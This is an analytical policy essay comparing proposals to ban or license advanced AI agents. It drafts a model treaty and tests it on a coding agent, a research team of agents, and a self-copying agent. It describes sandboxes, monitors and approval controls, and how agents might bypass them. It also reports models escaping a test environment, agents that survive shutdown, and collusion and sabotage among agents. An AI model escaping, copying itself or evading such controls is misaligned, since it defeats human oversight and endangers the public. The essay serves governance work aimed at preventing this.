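The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 and has more than 300 prominent supporters, including 15 winners of a Nobel or Turing prize. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes limits on computation and licences for powerful systems. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) focuses on agents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation. MIRI expects superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every intellectual task, to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development.

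| Proposal | Banned | Regulated | Threshold | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Left to negotiators; examples include systems that can copy themselves or that nobody can stop | Advanced systems, through national licences and audits | None yet | National regulators and an international inspection body |
| Aguirre | Any model above either limit on computation | Other systems, by autonomy, generality and intelligence | 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ a second in use | National regulators, controls built into chips and later an international agency |
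| Mitchell and colleagues | Agents that write and run their own code beyond set limits | Agents under some human control | The highest of five levels | None named |
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Medium-sized training runs | Ban above 10²⁴ operations; approval and monitoring from 10²² | A coalition led by the United States and China |

The red-lines campaign asked governments to reach an agreement, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. It endorses no particular list of red lines, but its examples fall into uses, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons, and "behaviours", meaning what systems can do. In the second group, the suggested bans on self-copying and unstoppable systems cover development. The others are narrower and would let a laboratory keep the systems, since they cover only deployment for systems that help people make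 weapons of mass destruction and only "uncontrolled release" for agents that attack computer networks.

The campaign has held six workshops in five countries and spoken with diplomats from more than twenty. It reports that the same six dangers, including loss of control, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, came up every time. This is only modest evidence of agreement, because people who attend such workshops are probably more worried than most governments. In late November 2026 the EU was still renewing its push for a global AI pact (Uuk), so governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. A more realistic first result would be a resolution or ministerial statement that opened negotiations, which the campaign also suggested for 2026.

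Aguirre sorts systems by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with none of these faces no special rules. A system with one may need a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before release. A system with two needs registration before training, then a safety case and independent audits. For a system with all three, the developer must have its safety plan approved before training, and must later guarantee that the risk of major harm stays within authorised levels. The developer would also be strictly liable for harm the system causes, meaning that victims need not prove carelessness.

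Under Aguirre's scheme, a system that lacks one of the three strengths moves down a level but still has duties, whereas a weapon that lacks one property on China's list escapes the rules. The scheme could, however, be too strict with products like the holiday planner. Aguirre counts OpenAI's o3 as strong in intelligence, so a planner built on a newer model could easily qualify as strong in all three. It would then need a government's approval before training, even though it only books hotels.

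The limit on computation is a backstop. At 10²⁰ operations a second, a system would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to perform 10²⁷ operations. No known model had exceeded the limit when Aguirre proposed it in March 2025. If training efficiency has since improved sixfold a year, training a model of the same ability took only about 4 × 10²⁵ operations by December 2026. Aguirre expected such improvements and would let the international agency lower the limit. Until it did, control would depend mainly on the licences.

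Mitchell and colleagues, four researchers at Hugging Face, define their levels by how much of a program the model controls:

1. it produces text that does not affect what the program does next;
2. it chooses between paths that a person has written;
3. it chooses a tool and the inputs for it;
4. it decides which steps to take and when to stop;
5. it writes new code and runs it.

They reviewed products, marketing and research for the benefits and risks of each level, and concluded that risks to people grow as users hand over control. At the first four levels, developers decide what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. At the fifth level, the agent can write its own code to get around that block.

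The proposed ban can be read in two ways. The paper's table of levels puts any agent that writes and runs code at the fifth level, so the ban would cover ordinary programming assistants. The text describes fully autonomous agents as those that run code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exempt an assistant confined to a closed network. The second reading is better because it would ban only agents that run code without such constraints, and would still allow the common and useful ability to write and run code within them.

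Scher and colleagues have the clearest two-tier structure, with a "Strict Threshold" for the ban and a "Monitored Threshold" for the conditions. They would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 powerful chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the time 16 of them need to reach each threshold is:

- **for 10²² operations:** 10²² ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days;
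- **for 10²⁴ operations:** about 160 million seconds, or five years.

A small laboratory could therefore cross the lower threshold unnoticed but would find it hard to reach the upper one. But developers could no longer train new models of a size that was already common in 2025, although people could keep using existing ones. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit.

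Better training methods would also weaken these thresholds, so the agreement restricts research into AI algorithms as well. Inspectors would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. The research restriction is the most intrusive part of the plan, because it limits what scientists may study and because new ideas are far easier to hide than data centers.

### Lost benefits, vague lines and unequal compliance

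A ban on capability also stops good uses of that capability. According to Mitchell and colleagues, supporters of very advanced AI hope it will help with climate change and hunger and bring large economic gains. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over such systems, and they find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy. That goes too far, since their own review found that agents can become more helpful and efficient as they need less guidance. Aguirre argues more convincingly that "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three strengths, could deliver most of the benefits in medicine and science. This is plausible for a system that analyses scans, but less so for work that is valuable because nobody has to supervise it.

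Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry, give up the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They consider this worthwhile because many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. Their conclusion follows easily if that figure is roughly right and the agreement would remove much of the risk, but someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 could reasonably prefer conditions to a ban.

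Vagueness is a problem for every proposal that describes the danger in words, because people will disagree about when an agent has "significantly" improved itself or when a system matches human experts. Scher and colleagues avoid this by counting computing operations, and Aguirre defends computation as a "very imperfect" measure that inspectors can at least verify. Drafters have to choose between a precise limit that only roughly tracks the danger and one that tracks it more closely but is open to dispute.

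The better choice depends partly on who settles disputes about a ban's wording. The EU's ninth ban relies on words such as "reasonable" and "adequate", but regulators can issue guidance on them and courts can interpret them. The CCW has no such court, so each government can interpret a vague word in its own favour, as Turkey did with "must". A purely international ban therefore needs more precise wording than a national law.

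The hardest objection is that some states may refuse to stop. If the United States paused alone, Scher and colleagues estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the two countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They propose starting with both countries and pressuring the rest through export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, disrupting dangerous projects. *Article I* of a related draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes further and would allow only members to own chips that could, if unsupervised, lead to superintelligence. This gives states a strong reason to join but also makes every other country depend on rules that two governments largely control.

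Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues in a commentary for the defence institute RUSI that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody could control. Governments agree that an uncontrollable missile is useless, but some may believe they could control superintelligence and their rivals could not. Those governments would have to be persuaded of the danger before they saw a common interest. In the July 2026 version of the MIRI paper, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still acknowledge that the political will does not exist.

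Military exemptions also do more damage to a ban on a capability than to a ban on particular uses, because a capability ban only works if everyone complies. An EU ban on emotion recognition in offices can protect office workers even if an army uses the same software, but a ban on training superintelligence would fail if one army trained it.

### Weapons treaties as a model

Most of these proposals are modeled on nuclear and chemical treaties. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says its opening article follows the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, draws on that treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, while Aguirre wants an agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. The red-lines campaign cites eight international agreements to show that bans are possible, including the Mine Ban Treaty but not the CCW. It treats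 autonomous weapons as one of the things to ban, not as a source of rules for other AI, so the comparison between the two-tier weapons texts and rules for general agents rests on the texts themselves.

One of the campaign's examples, a ban on systems that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose control of them, is close to the ban that France and Germany proposed for weapons outside human command. Mitchell and colleagues also want "meaningful human oversight" of agents that are not fully autonomous, much as many states want meaningful human control of the weapons they would still allow. But Mitchell and colleagues mention autonomous weapons only as background, and note that these weapons raise ethical questions beyond those of purely digital agents. For example, part of the case for banning weapons that hunt people is that a machine should not decide who dies, which gives no reason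 to ban an agent that moves money.

The nuclear model appeals to people who want to control how developers make AI, because advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are expensive and few companies can produce them. An autonomous weapon needs little more than a camera, a processor and an explosive, all of which are widely available, so the CCW talks concentrate instead on what a weapon does and how people use it.

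The choice between the two approaches depends on when an agent becomes dangerous. If the danger comes mainly from the tools and permissions that people give it, rules like those for weapons can work, because someone can still refuse to grant them. If a model could escape from its developer during training or testing, rules that apply only once it is in use would come too late, and drafters would also need to limit training.

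## A worked draft for general AI agents

The short draft instrument below is an exercise, and no government or campaign has proposed it. It follows the weapons texts wherever they can be adapted to general agents.

> **Article 1. Scope.** An AI agent is a connected set of one or more AI models and other software that can choose and take actions over many steps without a person choosing each one, if those actions can be hard to undo or can affect people who have not agreed to them. Regulators shall judge an agent by the access it has and by the greatest freedom its settings allow. Agents that work together on a task count as one agent.
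>
> **Article 2. Prohibitions.** Nobody may build, run or supply an agent that (a) can copy itself, including its model, to computers that its operator does not control; (b) can raise its own limits or replace its own model without a person's approval; or (c) its operator cannot reliably stop, along with its copies and pending actions. A licensed laboratory may keep such an agent in a closed network for testing or for developing defences, and must delete it when that work ends.
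>
> **Article 3. Conditions.** The operator of any other agent must (a) list the tools, accounts and computers it may use; (b) set an expiry time and caps on its spending and on the number of effects it may have; (c) have a person approve every action that is hard to undo, through a control that the agent cannot bypass; and (d) keep a log that neither the agent nor the operator can alter. Developers and assemblers must build the controls that operators need.
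>
> **Article 4. Compliance.** Before first use, and after any material change to the model, its safeguards, its tools or its permissions, the assembler must test the agent and send the results to a national regulator. If the agent exceeds a mark in the annex, an outside body must test it, and the assembler must prove that Article 2 does not apply. Inspectors may test agents, train copies of their models and read their logs. Operators must report serious incidents within three days. Articles 1 to 3 also bind armed forces and security services, which may use their own inspectors.
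>
> **Article 5. Updating.** The annex lists tests, the marks that trigger outside testing, and an amount of training compute, initially 10²⁵ operations. A technical committee shall review the annex every six months. Its changes take effect after 60 days unless a majority of the parties objects. The committee may not add or remove prohibitions.

### Where the clauses come from

The box numbers in the table refer to the December 2025 rolling text of the GGE on LAWS, and paragraph 25 is the September 2026 definition.

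| Draft clause | Weapons provision | Departure |
|---|---|---|
| Art. 1, definition | Paragraph 25 | "Connected" replaces "operating together"; lasting or unwanted effects replace loss of life |
| Art. 2(a), copying | Box III(2), effects that people cannot anticipate and limit | Names one ability instead of referring to existing law |
| Art. 2(b), own limits | Box III(7C), changes to the mission | Moves from a condition to a ban |
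| Art. 2(c), stopping | Box III(7D), deactivation | Moves from a condition to a ban; a timer alone is not enough |
| Art. 2, laboratories | Box III(4), stocks kept for training and countermeasures | Adds a licence and a closed network |
| Art. 3(a) and (b) | Box III(7B) and (7E), limits on the operation | Restores the cap on engagements, now counted in effects |
| Art. 3(c), approval | Box III(7A), human assessment | Applies only to actions that are hard to undo |
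| Art. 3(d), logs | Traceability, in the June 2026 text | Keeps a requirement that the final report dropped |
| Art. 3, building controls | Box III(8), design and development | Keeps a requirement that the final report dropped |
| Art. 4, tests | Box IV(1), (2) and (4), reviews and testing | Results go to a regulator |
| Art. 4, incidents | Box V(5), internal investigation | Reports leave the organisation |
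| Art. 4, inspectors | None | Follows the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Art. 5 | Paragraph 25(c), later changes to the definition | A majority can block a change, but a single state cannot |

Article 2 differs most from the weapons texts. Their prohibitions are based on humanitarian law, and the September report relied on it even more. Human Rights Watch noted that the final version narrowed the scope from all international law to humanitarian law only. No comparable body of law covers agents, so the draft names three abilities instead. Two of them, which concern changing limits and stopping, appear in the weapons text only as conditions. A munition that violates both conditions still runs out of fuel, but a program that has copied itself to other computers can run for as long as those computers do.

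The word "connected" in Article 1 addresses Sari's objection in EJIL: Talk! that a component might count as part of a weapon merely because it could contribute to an attack. Under this wording, a mapping website that an agent has never had access to is not part of the agent. A major drawback is that the definition also excludes a model with no software around it.

Article 5 sets a review every six months because training efficiency improves an estimated sixfold each year. At that rate, the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 2.4 (√6) between reviews, so the committee would have to lower the threshold from 10²⁵ operations to about 4 × 10²⁴ at its first meeting.

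Weapons negotiators also test their rules on cases. For the expert group's last session, the UN's disarmament research institute scheduled four workshops on battlefield scenarios, each with legal questions for the delegates, according to UNODA. The three cases below test rules for agents in the same way and are based, where possible, on systems documented in 2026.

### A coding agent in one repository

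A software company gives an agent access for one working day to one repository, which stores a program's code and the history of its changes. The agent can edit the code and run it in a closed environment with no internet connection. A person must approve the new version before it goes to customers.

Agents of this kind are useful but make many mistakes. Digital Applied (2026) quotes results from Anthropic's June report on Claude Fable 5, then the newest model in its line. On FrontierCode, a test of realistic programming tasks, the model scored 46.3 per cent on the main set and 29.3 per cent on a harder subset called Diamond. It ranked first on both, but about seven in ten of its Diamond solutions did not pass. Anthropic has since released two more versions, so today's agents probably do better.

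The draft narrowly places this agent in the regulated tier. The company could argue that the agent falls outside the rules altogether. The edits affect nobody outside the company until the release, the company can undo them from the repository's history, and a person decides whether to release. By that argument, the agent would be equivalent to a missile fired at one tank, which paragraph 25 exempts.

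The argument fails because of the sentence in Article 1 about "the greatest freedom its settings allow". If the company can switch the approval step off, the regulator must judge the agent as though that step were off. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for customers, has advice both for users who approve steps as the agent works and for those who put approval rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. Anyone who can edit those instructions can quickly remove the rules.

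So the regulator would need to know where the approval step is enforced. If it is only a sentence in the prompt, it works only as long as the agent follows it, and the company is in breach of Article 3(c). If the repository refuses to release anything without a named person's credentials, the agent cannot bypass the step. The regulator would also want the list of permissions and a record of someone's failed attempt to reach the internet from inside the closed environment. That record shows why Article 2(a) does not apply.

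A supplier would have a better case for exemption if its product had no way to turn off approval. Exempting the supplier would still be wrong if a release contained thousands of changed lines that the approver could not have read.

### A team of agents doing AI research

The second system is a team of agents that does AI research for three weeks on a large computing cluster. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the nearest documented case, in which 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led and 999 helped. They received 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 results from an earlier proof. They organised the rest of the work themselves through a shared database.

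Anthropic gave each agent on the team its own sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer with no internet access. An automatic classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. The model ran elsewhere and the agents reached it through a gateway, so an agent that broke out of its sandbox would not have taken the model with it.

AI research would weaken this arrangement. Agents that study or retrain models need access to the models' weights, possibly including their own. They would also have more time to come across a flaw in the sandbox, since 1,000 agents running for three weeks would work 504,000 hours, nearly 18 times as many as in the mathematics run. And a misleading research result may go unnoticed for months, whereas a proof checker can reject a false proof at once.

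Article 2(b) determines the team's tier. The team may train as many experimental models as it likes, but it is banned if it can replace its own model with one of them without a person's approval. If the new models stay in storage until a person approves them, the team is in the regulated tier.

The annex would give little warning here. Suppose the cluster has 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In three weeks, or about 1.8 million seconds, it can perform:

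10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 1.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations

A model trained with all of that would still fall below the 10²⁵ threshold, even if a better training method had made it stronger than its predecessor. The regulator would have to rely on the annex's tests of ability.

As evidence, the regulator would need the gateway's logs, a record of every model that ran on the cluster, proof that only a person could add a model to the team, and tests of the whole team. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments on groups of Claude agents, and warns that harmless quirks in single agents might compound into unwanted results. Article 1 counts a team as one agent because of these risks.

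A rival developer or a foreign government could fairly dispute the result, arguing that a team which designs its successor, writes the tests for it and recommends it to a busy manager has in effect replaced its own model. Article 2(b) requires a person's approval but sets no standard for what that person must know. A better version would require tests that the team had no part in writing.

### An agent that copies itself and survives a shutdown order

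The third system is partly hypothetical. Its closest real counterpart is the pair of OpenAI models that escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. Breaking into another company's network is one of the harder steps for an agent trying to copy itself there. But an agent of the third kind must also take its model with it, find chips that can run it, and keep working after its operator orders it to stop. The July incident did not measure those abilities.

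The draft bans this agent under both Article 2(a), for copying itself, and Article 2(c), for continuing to run after the shutdown command. Because "or" joins the three prohibitions, a regulator needs to prove only one. The easiest way is to test the agent in a closed network and show that it copies itself or that a copy is still running after the shutdown command. Network records would help investigate a suspected escape outside the laboratory. Sending a one-terabyte model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, for example, takes about 2.2 hours, and few other programs send out that much data without being asked to.

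Article 2(a), like paragraph 25, depends on what a system can do, so it would not help the developer to say that the agent copied itself only because the testers told it to. A stronger defence is that the test was too easy. If testers leave an administrator's password in an open file, they learn that the agent can use a password, but little about what it could do on properly secured networks. The regulator should therefore publish which weaknesses the agent exploited and how common they are.

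The exception for licensed laboratories is also likely to be disputed. The limit on quantity in the December 2025 weapons text would mean little for software, so the draft relies on the closed network instead, but the July incident began in a test environment.

### Changing one fact at a time

| Change | Coding agent | Research team | Self-copying agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Regulated, after a new test | Regulated if a person approves the model, otherwise banned | Banned unless it has lost both abilities |
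| No approval step | Regulated but in breach; banned if it can release changes to its own controls | Banned | Banned |
| Published weights | Regulated; publication not covered | Regulated while confined; publication not covered | Banned; publication not covered |
| Military user | Regulated, with the army's own inspectors | Regulated, with the army's own inspectors | Banned, but an army may claim the laboratory exception |

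A new model can greatly change an agent's skill without changing its tier. In the June results, replacing Claude Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 raised the Diamond score from 13.4 to 29.3 per cent. With that upgrade, the coding agent would still have one repository and no internet connection. It would move into the banned tier only if it could break out of its closed environment. A programming score is poor evidence of that ability, so the new test in Article 4 has to include direct attempts to break out.

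An agent's behaviour can also change while its model stays the same. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. If a company with approved access switched its coding agent from Fable to Mythos, an inspector who compared hashes of the weights would find no difference. Article 4 therefore also requires a new test when an agent's safeguards change.

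The effect of removing the approval step depends on what is in the repository. If it holds the code for a shopping website, the agent can publish a faulty checkout page. That breaks Article 3(c) and may be expensive, but the agent stays in the regulated tier. If the repository holds the software that enforces the agent's own spending cap and permissions, the agent can rewrite those limits and release the new version itself, so Article 2(b) bans the agent. The model, task and settings are the same in both cases, so a regulator has to look at the files to know which tier applies.

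The draft has no military exemption, so an agent stays in the same tier when an army uses it, but the army could end up checking its own compliance. It could run the research team on a secret cluster and have its own officers confirm that a person approves every new model, and other governments would be unable to verify this. The draft also has no rules about the purpose of an agent's work. The coding agent might write the target-recognition software for a loitering munition. The CCW definition would cover the munition and the draft would cover the agent, but neither would require anyone to tell the munition's legal reviewers that an agent wrote the code.

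The draft's worst fault is that it doesn't restrict the publication of model weights. A model on its own is not an agent under Article 1, so a developer could legally publish the weights of the model behind the self-copying agent the day after a regulator banned the agent. Anyone who downloaded the weights could then rebuild the agent.

Article 2(a) would also become too strict for people who use published models harmlessly. A model is much easier to copy when its weights are on a public website than when they are locked in a company's data centre. If the holiday planner with the capped card ran on a published model, it could in principle rent a server, download its own model and start a second planner on an account to which only it has the password. The planner's operator arguably would not control that server, so the draft would ban the planner even though it allows the publication of a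 model that can break into hospitals.

### Repairing the ban on copying

A better Article 2(a) would separate the agent from the model:

> (a) Nobody may build, run or supply an agent that can copy itself and its model to other people's computers without the owners' permission. Nobody may publish a model's weights, or give them to an unlicensed person, if licensed testers can build such an agent from the model with publicly available tools and further training that uses at most 1 per cent of the original training compute.

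The holiday planner is legal again because the company renting out the server has agreed to the rental. The classifications of the coding agent and the confined research team do not change. A developer may still offer a model with dangerous skills through its own servers if the agents built on it cannot break out, but the developer may not publish the model's weights.

The first sentence lets some dangerous agents through. An agent with enough money could spread by renting servers honestly, and the new Article 2(a) would not cover it. Article 2(c) would cover it only if someone could show that the operator was unable to stop all the copies.

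The second sentence costs useful models. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers want to publish 100 models a year and that 10 of them could support a self-copying agent. No test will sort them perfectly, so the regulator has to choose how strict to be:

| | Strict test | Lenient test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models blocked | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Dangerous models published | 1 | 4 |
| Harmless models blocked | 18 of 90 | 3 of 90 |

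The strict test keeps an additional three dangerous models off the internet and blocks an additional 15 harmless ones. Those 15 might include a model that a hospital wanted to run on its own computers because the hospital is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company. Even the dangerous models would have had good uses, such as helping small firms find flaws in their own networks.

The strict test is still the better choice with these figures, because a developer whose harmless model fails can publish it a year later, after a better test, but nobody can recall a dangerous model that thousands of people have downloaded. The case for it is weaker if dangerous models are rare. If only 1 in 100 is dangerous, a test with the same error rates blocks about 20 harmless models for every 100 tested and catches the dangerous one only nine times in ten. Testing only models that exceed a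 mark in the annex would avoid blocking many of the harmless ones.

The limit of 1 per cent on further training also leaves a gap. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, it allows the testers 10²³. A company with 1,000 chips of the kind in the cluster could use that much in about three days and then keep training past the limit. A higher limit would catch more models that someone could make dangerous, but at 100 per cent the testers could in effect train a new model and would learn little about the one they were supposed to test. Tools also improve after publication, so a model that legitimately passes in December 2026 might support a self-copying agent by 2028. Under the redraft, publishing that model would still have been legal, and a regulator could act only against the people running the agents, if it could find them.
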